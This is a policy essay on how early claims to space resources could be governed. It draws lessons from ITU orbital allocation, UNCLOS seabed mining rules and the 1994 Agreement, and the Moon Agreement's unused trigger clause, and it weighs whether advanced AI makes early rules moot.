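A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays over the same spot. There is only one such orbit, and satellites close together on the same frequency interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, originally handled positions on a "first come, first served" basis. A country filed its plans, negotiated with any country whose satellites might suffer interference, and registered the result. Later arrivals had to plan their satellites around those already registered.

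This system rewarded early filing as well as early launching. Governments and companies registered "paper satellites" they had no real plan to build. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) explains that filers could use these filings to block competitors, or sell or lease the rights.

In December 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Their *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), usually called the Bogotá Declaration, argued that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and is therefore not part of outer space, so the rule of non-appropriation would not apply to it. The declaration also denied that satellites already in place had gained any right to stay. It called the existing arrangement a "technological partition of the orbit" and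 said this amounted to national appropriation by the countries able to launch satellites.

The legal argument was weak, since every orbit around the Earth depends on the planet's gravity. The signatories also had no way to remove a satellite. The Space Studies Institute records that they repeated their claim at the close of an ITU conference in February 1977 and declared that they were not bound by its decisions about satellites above them. But Oberst (2002) writes in *Equitable Access To Space* that the claim "was not taken seriously". As late as 2015, the United States, Japan, Britain and 14 other countries formally told the ITU that they could not recognise the claim.

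The complaint behind the claim had much more success than the claim itself. The 1977 conference planned satellite television broadcasting in advance and generally gave each country outside the Americas five channels, whether or not it could use them yet. It opened in January, little more than a month after the Bogotá meeting, so the declaration cannot have been the main reason for the plan.

A second plan followed in 1988, covering services such as telephony. *ORB-88 adopts plans and regulatory provisions for geostationary satellites* (1988) reports that it provided each ITU member with one orbital position and a set of frequencies for a satellite serving its own territory. Countries that already had satellites gave up very little. The plan listed existing systems in a separate part, and even an unbuilt system counted as existing if the ITU had received its details before 8 August 1985. The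 plan covered only certain frequency bands, and in most others newcomers still had to negotiate with whoever had filed first.

Later users weakened some of the reserved shares. According to ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), after the broadcasting plan was revised in 2000, operators added more and more satellites beyond those in the plan, often by "implicit agreement". Under this rule, a country that failed to object in time counted as having agreed. The extra signals left most of the reserved positions in Europe, Africa, Asia and Australasia with less protection from interference.

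In 2023 governments replaced 40 countries' degraded entries in the 1988 plan with better ones and gave South Sudan its first. They also stopped treating silence as consent to serious interference with the plan. But in March 2025 seven ITU members, including Estonia and Timor-Leste, still had no position in it, mostly because they had joined later. Some of the plan's technical assumptions are also obsolete, such as ground stations with dishes 2.7 or 5.5 metres across, which are much larger than those many customers now use. A guaranteed share can therefore lose much of its value before its owner is ready to use it.

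No comparable plan reserves places in low Earth orbit, below about 2,000 kilometres. By July 2026 SpaceX operated about two-thirds of the active satellites there, according to Phenomenal World, which argues that this early occupation is hard to reverse.

### Seabed sites and the pioneer investors

Companies began serious prospecting for deep-sea nodules between 1958 and 1968. By the time states adopted UNCLOS in 1982, some companies had spent heavily on surveys, and their governments wanted to protect those investments.

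The conference offered them a deal in a separate text, Resolution II. A state, or a group of companies backed by a state, could register as a "pioneer investor" and get exclusive rights to explore one site, but it could not start commercial mining. In return, it had to explore a second site for the ISA's planned mining arm and train people chosen by the ISA's preparatory commission. By 1998 the United Nations counted seven registered pioneers: China, France, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and a group called the Interoceanmetal Joint Organization. The ISA later took them on as contractors.

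The United States, Britain, West Germany and other Western countries also set up their own system, passing national licensing laws and agreeing in the early 1980s to respect each other's sites. France and Japan took part in both systems, which shows how useful it was for a claimant to have its site recognised by as many governments as possible.

Everyone gave up fairly little in the deal, because nobody had a working mine. It brought many early claimants into the regime, and most of the other industrialised countries followed after the mining rules changed in 1994. But the United States never joined, and American companies are now applying to mine under the same 1980 law.

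### What made redistribution possible?

The law ratified early claims when other states could make similar ones, as with the continental shelf. It offered concessions to win over claimants who had spent money but extracted nothing, as with the seabed pioneers. It redistributed fishing rights and, to a lesser extent, orbital positions, and several conditions helped make that possible.

**The resource lasted or could be divided.** Fish reproduce, so a country that took over a well-managed fishery could expect a catch every year. Satellites wear out, and the ITU could reserve positions and frequencies for later without switching off anyone's satellite. Oil is different because nobody can redistribute it once it has been burned.

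**The early users needed other people's consent.** A satellite operator depends on its neighbours not to drown out its signal, so even the leading countries had good reason to stay in the ITU. Japan wanted to continue fishing in American and Soviet waters, so it had to keep negotiating as its quotas fell.

**Coastal states could enforce the new rule.** Iceland seized a British fishing vessel, and Britain sent warships to rescue it. Coastal states did not always win such confrontations, but they were close to the fish and could return every season. The Bogotá signatories had no similar power over satellites 36,000 kilometres above them.

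**Powerful countries gained too.** Miles counts the United States and the Soviet Union as the main winners in the North Pacific. The Soviet Union lost fishing grounds around the world but gained control of rich waters off its own coast. The north-west Pacific supplied about a third of the Soviet catch in 1975 and 58.5 per cent in 1984. Without that gain, the Soviet government would have had much more reason to resist.

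### Would those conditions hold far from Earth?

Some early claims would hold at first. Because sunlight does not run out, a later regime could reassign a sunlit ridge, but it could not reassign ice that a company had already used. Asteroids are numerous enough to reserve some for countries that cannot reach them yet, much as the ITU reserved orbital positions. States would need to create such a reserve early for it to be useful, because a resource can run out with little warning when the industry using it doubles every year.

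An early lunar industry would also depend on others for parts, customers and clear radio frequencies. According to the ITU, governments plan to discuss frequencies for the lunar surface at its 2027 conference. This gives them a little influence over any operator that wants protection from interference. However, the operator would need less from Earth as it made more of its own parts, and a country could replace outside customers by buying most of its own companies' output.

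Enforcement by neighbours is the condition least likely to hold. Each coastal state could declare a fishing zone and patrol it without waiting for a treaty. The Moon has no coastal states, so a country that wanted to redistribute an operator's crater would need either the consent of the operator's government or the ability to land there itself. Most countries are in much the same position as the Bogotá signatories in 1976, who could not enforce their claims. The Soviet Union accepted the new fishing rules because it gained coastal waters of its own, but a country far ahead in space would get nothing comparable in return for accepting redistribution.

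Growth rates make the comparison even less reassuring. The Soviet catch doubled about every ten years between 1950 and 1975, slowly enough to give coastal states time to organise against the fleet. Offshore oil production grew much faster. The United Nations puts it at under a million tons in 1954 and close to 400 million by the late 1960s, a doubling roughly every year and a half. Law let the early claimants keep that oil. Speed may have had little to do with this, since coastal states all wanted the same right, but none of these cases shows law taking a resource back from an industry growing that fast. In the 25 years it took to push back the fishing fleets, an industry in space would grow 32-fold if it doubled every five years and about 34 million-fold if it doubled every year.

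## Could rules written too early be the wrong rules?

Governments could avoid racing against an industry by agreeing on rules before it exists. They tried this with seabed mining, and several of the rules turned out badly. Negotiators drafted Part XI of UNCLOS, which covers mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, mostly in the 1970s, when they expected a mining boom before the end of the century. The boom never came, and in July 1994 states rewrote Part XI, less than four months before the convention took effect.

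### What was wrong with the first seabed rules?

Nodules contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and countries that mined these metals on land feared the competition. Under the text that the United Nations conference adopted in 1982, the ISA would set a yearly ceiling on seabed production. It would project world nickel consumption from the trend of the previous 15 years. Seabed mines could supply 60 per cent of the projected growth in consumption after mining began, plus an allowance for growth in the years just before.

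In the late 1970s nickel consumption was growing by about 4 per cent a year, which would have left room for eight to ten mines by 2000. Between 1972 and 1986 it grew by only about 1.6 per cent a year, which left room for about two, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues* (2002), a collection of papers from the talks that led to the rewriting. The ceiling fell so far because it depended on the increase in demand rather than total demand. Over 15 years, consumption rises by 80 per cent at 4 per cent annual growth, but by only 27 per cent at 1.6 per cent.

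The negotiators had foreseen that growth might slow. If the trend fell below 3 per cent, the ISA would use 3 per cent in its calculation, but seabed output could never exceed the actual growth in demand. The formula also gave land producers of the other three metals little protection.

Each contractor had to promise to license its mining technology to the Enterprise, the ISA's planned mining arm, on fair commercial terms whenever the ISA asked.

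States that joined the convention had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through long-term, interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. The convention also reserved 38,000 tonnes of nickel a year for the Enterprise under the production ceiling, and no single mine could produce more than 46,500 tonnes. If the ceiling left room for only two mines, the Enterprise could have claimed roughly half of the permitted production.

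By 1982 it was clear that the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Soviet Union and several other industrialised states would not join unless these rules changed. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) sets out the American objections. The Reagan administration argued that the production ceiling would deter mining, that compulsory licensing threatened intellectual property, and that the Enterprise's privileges might give it a monopoly. The administration said it could accept the treaty's basic structure if negotiators fixed these problems.

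The drafters planned a way to correct their mistakes, but the United States objected to that too. A conference would review the system fifteen years after commercial mining began. If it could not agree on changes within five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments that would bind all parties once three-quarters had ratified them. The United States might therefore have had to follow rules its Senate had never approved. The timing was also a problem, because the conference would not meet unless mining began.

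The replacement, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), changed nearly everything that industrialised states had complained about.

| Subject | 1982 rules | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A ceiling tied to growth in nickel demand | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Technology | Contractors must license it on request | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the market or get it through joint ventures |
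| The Enterprise | States finance its first mine | States owe it nothing, and it starts with joint ventures |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of exploration | An amount set by the Council, due once commercial production starts |
| Amendments | Three-quarters of the parties can bind the rest | No change to the mining rules without American consent, if the United States joins |

States began applying the 1994 Agreement provisionally on the day UNCLOS took effect, and it entered into force on 28 July 1996, according to United Nations treaty records. The original versions of these rules therefore never governed a mine. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) combines Part XI and the 1994 Agreement for convenience, and the Agreement prevails where they conflict.

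These mistakes did serious damage beyond mining. Because UNCLOS was a package, a dispute about mines that nobody was ready to build also kept most industrialised countries out of a treaty on navigation, fishing and pollution. Many states followed those other rules anyway, which limited the damage. But a space treaty that combined a speculative royalty scheme with urgent rules on landing sites or debris could have the same problem.

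### Nobody knows which resources will matter

Unlike the seabed negotiators, who knew which metals they were arguing about, negotiators on space resources would have to guess whether industry will mostly want polar ice, metals, helium-3 or sunlight, and where it will want them. A treaty built around the Moon's south pole might matter little if companies got their power from nuclear reactors instead of sunlight on the ridges there, or moved to the asteroids as soon as they could, as Metzger and colleagues recommend.

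This is a good argument against detailed rules for each resource, but a weaker one against rules that apply whatever a company digs up, such as a duty to tell others where it is working. Negotiators can also deal with resources one at a time. UNCLOS required the ISA to write rules for nodules first, and to cover any other mineral within three years of a member's request.

Waiting for better information makes agreement harder. Once governments know which crater holds the best ice, they also know which of them is likely to get it. The countries that expect to win then have less reason to agree to share.

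### Early rules could discourage investors

Governments could kill a young industry by taxing or regulating it before it earns anything. Under the 1982 rules for seabed mining, a company would have paid $500,000 to apply and then $1 million a year while it explored. By 1992 negotiators expected no commercial mining for at least another 10 to 15 years, so a company could have paid $10 million to $15 million in annual fees before it sold any metal. The Reagan administration warned of burdensome regulation of an "infant industry", and by 1990 private investment had, in the ISA's words, "virtually ceased".

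It is hard to know how much of that decline the rules caused, because metal markets were weak and state-run research had shrunk too. The 1994 Agreement removed most of the terms that investors disliked, yet 32 years later nobody has mined the Area commercially, which suggests that the rules were not the main obstacle.

Having no rules can also put investors off. At the end of 1991 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, told negotiators that a workable regime would give companies the certainty they needed to invest. International Seabed Authority contractors have since blamed the lack of regulations for their low spending on exploration, and President Trump's 2020 order said that legal uncertainty had discouraged some space companies.

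The annual fee, though unpopular, was meant to stop speculators from holding good sites that serious miners wanted. Lunar sites could attract speculators too. A fee that rises the longer a company leaves a site unused would probably deter them at less cost to companies that are working their sites.

### Powerful states will discard rules they dislike

The history of Part XI gives this objection weight. Developing countries won compulsory technology transfer and a publicly financed mining company in the treaty text, then lost both because the countries with the money and machines did not join. The United States still did not join after these concessions, although Oxman judged that the 1994 Agreement substantially met its objections. A country with a large lead in space might be even harder to satisfy.

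But the 1994 Agreement kept the common heritage principle, the ban on claims of sovereignty over the Area, and the ISA itself. Contractors must still set aside sites for the Enterprise. The General Assembly adopted the Agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and most industrialised countries then accepted a system with an international regulator. They might not have created one if they had started from nothing in 1994.

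The Reagan administration's objections also suggest that early rules have some influence. It wanted a text that would "not set other undesirable precedents for international organizations", and it would have had little reason to worry about such precedents if strong countries could simply ignore them. Waiting is also a poor remedy for inequality in power, because a country that can discard a rule now will probably find it even easier to refuse one after its industry has grown a thousandfold.

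### Could later AI solve the problem?

If AI can soon do most research, governments might do better to wait for its help. The most sweeping version of this argument treats almost all early work as wasted, because superintelligent AI could design better rules than we can if it is aligned. If it is misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), it may take over and no space treaty will matter.

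MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, they see limited value in spending more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. They propose several tests for deciding when a problem can wait:

- **Does the problem arise before AI can help with it?** Someone might use moderately capable AI to seize power in a country before anyone could ask a more capable system how to prevent it.
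- **Do chances to act close early?** Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later.
- **Will the parties still agree once they know who is ahead?** A likely winner may accept limits that an actual winner would refuse.

Advice from AI could arrive in time for most questions about space industry, because current forecasts suggest that AI could automate much of research years before anyone has a large factory on the Moon. The exceptions are the first landing sites, the first safety zones and national mining laws, some of which already exist.

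The case for early action is stronger on the second test. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. A binding treaty by 2027 now looks very unlikely, but even a set of principles could shape what governments later consider normal. Institutions are also slow for reasons that better advice does not remove, so talks may need to start well before the rules are needed.

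### Would rivals agree once they knew who was ahead?

The last test rests on MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of a country that prefers a guaranteed 20 per cent to a 20 per cent chance of everything. On average, both options give the country 20 per cent. The guarantee is better only for a country that dislikes risk because each additional gain is worth less to it than the one before.

A simple calculation shows how this could produce a deal. Suppose each country values its share by the square root of its size, so four times as much is worth only twice as much. A guaranteed 20 per cent is then worth √20, or about 4.5 units, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √100, or 2 units. A guaranteed 4 per cent is also worth 2 units, so the country would accept as little as that instead of gambling.

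The table shows the same calculation for two rivals when one of them will win everything unless they make a deal. The last column gives the share left after each receives the minimum it would accept.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum share | Rival's minimum share | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
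| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the odds are even, the two countries have half of everything to divide as they like, and both can come out better off. As the leader grows more certain of winning, there is less to gain from a deal, until the leader has no selfish reason to make one. Better AI could help them find an agreement while the odds are even, but it could not recreate the uncertainty after one side had won.

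The argument's first assumption is about risk. A square root may fairly describe how countries value wealth, since a country that is already rich gains little from another trillion dollars, but it fits military power less well. A government that thinks a share below half would leave it at its rival's mercy might prefer to gamble on winning outright.

Both sides must also roughly agree on the odds. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 64 per cent. Those demands add up to 128 per cent, so no deal is possible. Governments often overrate their own chances, so this could be a serious problem.

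The most demanding assumption is that the winner will keep its promise. When the time comes to hand over the rival's share, the winner may no longer need anything from the rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse call making such commitments credible "very challenging", though they hope AI could help. The rival would also have to take less on trust if it received part of its share early, perhaps as launch capacity or working machinery.

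Even a deal that works perfectly might do little for most of the world. On the same calculation, a country with a 1 per cent chance of winning would accept one ten-thousandth of the total. The two leading powers could agree before the race was decided and still leave everyone else with almost nothing, so smaller countries need a principle of sharing as well as an early deal.

### Would early space rules survive advanced AI?

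Some critics think that work on space rules before advanced AI will have almost no effect. In an online discussion, one of them distinguished between working out which rules would achieve a given aim and getting people to want good aims. An aligned superintelligence could quickly redo all the earlier work on choosing rules, but persuading people to care about others might need more preparation.

A defender of early work conceded much of this and was less enthusiastic about long-term space rules than about AI safety. But he thought the chance that early work on space rules would make a difference was "not quite zero". He also noted that the same objection applies to almost any attempt to improve government before AI arrives.

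Another critic argued that if AI permanently locked in the rules for space, it would presumably lock in dictatorships, military power and inequality as well. Nobody could fix all of these in ten years, the critic said, so people should concentrate on preventing AI from locking anything in.

That seems right as a matter of priorities, since a treaty on lunar ice would protect very little if one government controlled the most powerful AI. But space differs from the critic's other examples because hardly anyone owns anything there yet, so a government can accept limits on future claims without giving up much it already has. Reforming a dictatorship is far harder. Early work on space rules also takes fairly little effort, so even a modest chance of success could justify it. It would be harder to justify if it distracted many people from making AI safe.

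### Which rules depend on forecasts?

Production ceilings, fixed fees and compensation for particular industries all depend on guesses about demand, prices and costs. So does a duty to finance a public mining company, because its backers need some idea of whether they will get their money back. In space, the right size for a safety zone would depend on how accurately future landers can navigate and how much dust they raise.

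Forecasts matter much less for rules about who may claim territory, who must supervise a company, where operators must register their activities and who settles disputes. A ban on claiming sovereignty over the Moon makes sense whether industry wants water or metal, and whether it arrives in 2035 or 2085. A change in the price of nickel will not make such rules obsolete, though they can still be unwise or unpopular.

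Rules based on shares can adapt to some changes that negotiators don't foresee. Reserving half of all mining sites for countries that arrive later could work with two mines or two hundred, as long as the reserved sites are as good as the others. A percentage royalty adjusts when prices change, but negotiators must still guess what rate miners can afford.

The negotiators who rewrote Part XI settled on principles for production, payments and help for land-based miners, and left the detailed rules until commercial mining was imminent. The International Seabed Authority's papers record their view that it would be unwise to write those rules so far in advance.

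Postponing the decision spared them another formula like the nickel ceiling, but it did not lead to better rules later. ISA members are still arguing about payments and compensation, among other subjects, while an American mining application is already pending. Postponing a decision is therefore safer if states also agree what will happen when the postponement ends.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restrictions that would take effect only after a chosen event, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Negotiators would not have to predict when that will happen, but they would have to agree in advance on how to measure it and what the restrictions should be.

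## Do clauses that promise a later regime work?

Clauses that promise a later regime have a poor record so far. A trigger clause requires states to negotiate or act once a stated event occurs, which lets them postpone the details without dropping the subject. The Moon Agreement of 1979 contains one that nobody has used. The 1994 Agreement on seabed mining contains a stricter one with a two-year deadline. Nauru used it in 2021, and the deadline passed without a Mining Code.

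### What does the Moon Agreement promise?

In Article 11(5) of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), the parties promise to set up an international regime for mining the Moon "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The promise also covers every other body in the solar system except the Earth.

Article 11(7) lists the regime's main aims: orderly and safe development, rational management, more opportunities to use the resources, and an equitable sharing of the benefits. The sharing must give special consideration to developing countries and to countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon. The two groups would probably want very different shares, and the article has no formula for weighing their claims.

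Article 18 provides two ways to start a review of the Agreement. The question of a review goes onto the General Assembly's agenda automatically ten years after the Agreement enters into force. Once five years have passed, a third of the parties can also request a review conference, which the UN Secretary-General must convene if a majority of the parties agree. That conference must consider how to carry out Article 11(5).

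The Agreement does not define "feasible", and nobody has the power to decide which meaning applies. An engineer might call mining feasible once a robot has extracted a litre of water, while an investor might do so only once mining makes a profit.

### How did states agree on it?

Argentina proposed in July 1970 that lunar resources should be the common heritage of mankind. *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) traces the resulting dispute through UN records. The Soviet Union left the phrase out of its own draft in 1971. Two years later it objected that "heritage" was not a term in Soviet civil law and could only have a philosophical meaning. India and Iran sided with Argentina, while the United States accepted a form of shared ownership in different words.

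The argument held up the treaty for years. The United Nations' *Political and security questions* records that a working group settled it in the summer of 1979, using a draft Austria had prepared the year before. Under Article 11(1), the Moon and its resources are the common heritage of mankind, a principle that "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", in particular in the promise of a later regime.

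Developing countries got the phrase they wanted, and the Soviet Union got an assurance that the phrase meant nothing beyond the treaty's own text. But in that text the negotiators had agreed only on a name for the principle, and they left what it required to a regime that did not exist yet.

The two superpowers may never have taken the treaty very seriously. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* quotes an American intelligence memo from September 1971 that described the Soviet proposal as "largely a time consumer" for the UN's outer space committee and said the United States would support it. But one memo is weak evidence about talks that lasted another eight years, and in 1972 the American delegation made a serious proposal of its own, that states should give sixty days' notice of any mission to the Moon, which the Soviet Union opposed.

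IISL's *The role of the Moon Agreement in the governance of lunar activities* (2024), a submission to the UN from an institute of space lawyers, defends the postponement as "adaptive governance" because it lets states design the regime for present conditions rather than those of 1979. The fate of the first seabed rules supports this, but the Moon Agreement does little to make states return to the question.

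### Does the Agreement ban mining in the meantime?

The text of the Moon Agreement gives more support to the view that Australia, which is a party, could license a company to mine polar ice before the future regime exists. Article 11(3) says that nobody can own natural resources "in place", which implies that somebody could own them after removal. Article 11(8) requires all activities involving lunar resources to be compatible with the regime's aims, which makes most sense if some activities can start before the regime is set up.

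The drafting history also suggests that the treaty imposes no moratorium on mining. UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space, lists a moratorium among the controversial issues in the talks, so negotiators considered a ban and did not include one. The outer space committee also recorded its understanding that the article protecting the lunar environment would not prohibit mining. When the text reached the General Assembly, the United States said that the treaty imposed no moratorium. Menter reached the same conclusion in *Commercial Space Activities*, an early law article on the treaty, and guessed that mining might be thirty or more years away.

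The opposing argument is that if states must set up the regime when mining is *about to* become feasible, they presumably meant it to exist before anyone mined. McGill University considers this a possible reading. Some American politicians also worried about the word "heritage". Congressman John Breaux warned that states had already used common heritage to impose a moratorium on seabed mining, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980). *Space Solar Power Review* (1992) still treated the matter as an open question.

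The Agreement probably does not ban mining, but the Australian company would have to respect "equitable sharing" before anyone had agreed what that meant. A later regime might also claim part of the company's income.

### Why did so few states join?

American opponents of the Agreement focused on that risk. Ratiner (1979), in *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, warned Congress about the treaty three months before the General Assembly adopted it. A former American seabed negotiator, he spoke for the L-5 Society, which promoted settlements in space. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* quotes Art Dula, a Houston lawyer, who wrote that companies could not invest under the threat of "ex post facto appropriation of their investments by a nebulous future international regime". Aerospace companies took out advertisements against the treaty, and the two ranking members of the Senate Foreign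 Relations Committee asked the State Department to reconsider.

The United States never signed the Moon Treaty. By July 1980 the State Department's legal adviser was admitting that there was no chance the country would sign before 1981, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980).

Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010), three professors of space law, consider most of the criticism of the Moon Agreement unjustified and note that nearly all of it concerns the common heritage principle. They are right that the Agreement itself takes nothing from a mining company. But because it leaves the terms to be settled later, investors would have to accept terms they have not seen. That vagueness made agreement possible in 1979 but later became a reason not to ratify.

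The Agreement also imposes more detailed duties than the Outer Space Treaty, and Fukushima and Akiyama think these duties discouraged the major space powers. For example, a party must report every thirty days on any lunar mission longer than sixty days, at least for the first six months.

Countries were slow to ratify the Agreement. It needed only five ratifications to take effect, and Austria supplied the fifth in June 1984, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*. Of the 17 current parties, Armenia joined most recently, in January 2018. None of the five countries that have landed on the Moon is a party, although India signed in 1982. More than four times as many countries have signed the non-binding Artemis Accords.

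### What did the ten-year review produce?

The review came due in 1994. In one paragraph of a long resolution, *International cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1994), the UN General Assembly took note of its outer space committee's advice to "take no action at the present time". That was reasonable when nobody was close to mining the Moon, but the Agreement did not require the Assembly to revisit the question.

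A further review conference would need a request from six of the 17 parties and the agreement of nine. Marboe (2019), in *Reviewing the Moon Agreement or Amending the Outer Space Treaty?*, finds the parties split between firm supporters and countries that are indifferent or have distanced themselves. In 2008 Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico, the Netherlands, Pakistan and the Philippines issued a joint statement on the benefits of joining. Those seven could request a conference today, but two more parties would have to agree before it could be held.

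IISL argues that the parties should start now, given the plans for lunar bases, and asks why they have done nothing. It also questions parties' decisions to join separate efforts to make rules for the Moon. Australia and Mexico, for instance, have signed the Artemis Accords and see no conflict with the Agreement. Even if all 17 parties wrote a regime next year, it would bind only them. The regime would most need to cover companies from the United States, which told a UN meeting in April 2026 that the world does "not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues in space, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

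Saudi Arabia has left the Moon Agreement. It joined in 2012, signed the Artemis Accords in July 2022 and gave notice of withdrawal on 5 January 2023, which took effect a year later. According to McGill University, no state had withdrawn from a UN space treaty before. The Saudi government gave no reason. It may have seen the Agreement as an obstacle to its space programme, which aims to be among the world's top five, according to *Space Law of Saudi Arabia* (Volynskaya, 2023). Or it may simply have been tidying up its treaty commitments.

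Whatever the reason, the withdrawal shows another weakness in the Agreement. A party can leave on one year's notice, but a new regime would probably take much longer to negotiate. A country about to start mining could therefore wait until talks began and still have left before they finished.

### The seabed's two-year rule

The negotiators who rewrote the seabed rules in 1994 avoided several of these problems. Their clause works in three steps:

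1. A country whose company intends to apply for a mining contract asks the ISA's Council to finish the necessary regulations.
2. The Council has two years to adopt them.
3. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application anyway, using the principles in UNCLOS and the 1994 Agreement and any provisional rules it has adopted.

A letter from one government starts the two-year deadline for finishing the seabed mining regulations, so nobody has to judge whether mining is feasible. Nauru sent such a letter in June 2021 on behalf of NORI, the Metals Company subsidiary it sponsors. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with the regulations unfinished.

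The Council responded by setting a new target of 2025. It also declared that no one should mine commercially until the regulations were in place, but did not settle what it would do if an application arrived first. Members disagreed about the phrase "consider and provisionally approve". Some read it as an instruction to approve, while others replied that the Council could not really "consider" an application it had no power to refuse.

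The Council never had to choose, because NORI did not apply. The Metals Company planned to apply to the ISA in June 2025, but turned to the American licensing system three months earlier. The threat of mining without regulations had therefore put some pressure on the ISA for almost four years, but no one had tested it.

Nauru's letter had some effect, and the Council worked much harder on the regulations afterwards. But the letter also alarmed opponents of mining, and most of the 46 governments that now want a pause began calling for one after Nauru sent it. A two-year deadline was also far too short for work that has now taken twelve years.

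The rule for missed deadlines favoured governments that wanted mining. They could expect to benefit if talks failed, so they had less reason to accept high royalties or strict limits. Opponents should have had more reason to compromise, but they doubted that the Council would approve a mine without regulations. Each side could therefore think it was better off waiting.

### What does a working trigger need?

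| | Moon Agreement | Seabed two-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Mining is "about to become feasible" | A government requests the regulations for a company that plans to mine |
| Who declares it | Nobody | That government |
| Deadline | None | Two years |
| If talks fail | Nothing specified | The Council considers and provisionally approves a pending application |
| Result by December 2026 | Never used | Used once, no regulations |

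A working trigger needs a measurable event, someone with the power to declare that it has happened, a deadline, and a default rule that applies if talks fail. The Moon Agreement has none of these. The seabed rule formally has all four, but its default was ambiguous and could not take effect without an application.

The default rule, which applies until states agree, matters most because it determines who gains from delay. If companies may mine freely in the meantime, the countries able to mine can wait, and if nobody may mine, opponents of mining can. A default that both sides dislike would work better, such as limited mining for a fee that rises each year. It also has to be clear enough that both sides expect it to take effect.

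It is hard to decide who should declare that the event has happened. An operator's own government has an obvious reason to say that it hasn't happened yet, and a vote of all parties could turn into another negotiation. The safest arrangement is probably for an independent technical body to publish the measurements. The trigger would then take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to postpone it, whereas the Moon Agreement requires the parties to agree before they act.

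One clause of this general kind did work. Intelsat, an international organisation, built the first global network of communications satellites under interim agreements. MacAskill recounts in his essay for Forethought that talks on permanent agreements began after five years and that the agreements took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States had been more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. Unlike the parties to the Moon Agreement, Intelsat's members were already running a network together, so they had something to lose if the talks failed.

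### How early must the trigger fire?

If a trigger only starts negotiations, the industry keeps growing until they finish. By the growth formula given earlier, if talks take *T* years and the industry doubles every *d* years, the trigger must fire when the industry is no larger than this fraction of the scale that states want to prevent:

2^(−*T*/*d*)

| Years of talks | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 5 years |
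|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 76% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 18% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 25% |
| 27 (as for UNCLOS) | 0.0000007% | 0.009% | 2.4% |

In the earlier example, negotiating positions harden once the industry has a million tonnes of plant. If talks take ten years and the industry doubles every five, states can wait to start talks until it reaches 250,000 tonnes. If it doubles every year, they must start at about 1,000 tonnes, little more than three years after the first 100-tonne factory begins work.

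If talks took as long as those for UNCLOS and the industry doubled every year, the trigger would have to take effect when the industry's mass reached about 7 kilograms. The first factory would already weigh far more than that, so no trigger based on the industry's size could work. States would need to use an earlier event, such as a plant on Earth making most of its own parts.

The length of talks has to include every delay after the industry reaches the threshold. If measurements take a year to collect and publish, and the industry doubles every year, states must halve the threshold to compensate.

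It is much easier to decide when a rule should take effect if states have already written and ratified it. The trigger must leave only enough time for someone to measure the industry, declare that the trigger has been met and make operators comply. If that took two years, the trigger could be set at a quarter of the dangerous scale, even for an industry that doubled every year. States would still have to negotiate the rule, but they could do it before anyone had a large industry to protect.

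### Would a threshold of 1 per cent work?

MacAskill suggests "if… then" agreements on space resources that would take effect when an intelligence explosion begins or when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. The agreements could ban some uses, limit quantities or require international approval.

If Earth's economy did not grow, a space economy 1 per cent of its size would need 6.6 more doublings to match it. That would take 6.6 years if it doubled every year, about 13 years if it doubled every two years and 33 years if it doubled every five. Even 6.6 years is plenty of time for restrictions agreed in advance, but it would leave little room for negotiation if the 1 per cent threshold only started talks. Among the seven treaties compared earlier, only the Antarctic Treaty, the Montreal Protocol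 and the Outer Space Treaty took less than 6.6 years.

But Earth's economy would probably be growing too. If it doubled every two years while the space economy doubled every year, the ratio of the space economy to Earth's would double only every two years, and the 6.6 years would become about 13. If both doubled at the same rate, the ratio would never change, and the space economy could grow a thousandfold without reaching 1 per cent of Earth's. A ratio may therefore be a poor trigger if the concern is who occupies craters on the Moon.

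The definition is also a problem. Industry estimates from the mid-2020s put the space economy at around $600 billion a year, roughly half a per cent of world output. Nearly all of it comes from satellite services, ground equipment and government programmes. Under that definition, if satellite business doubled, restrictions on mining would take effect before any mining had begun.

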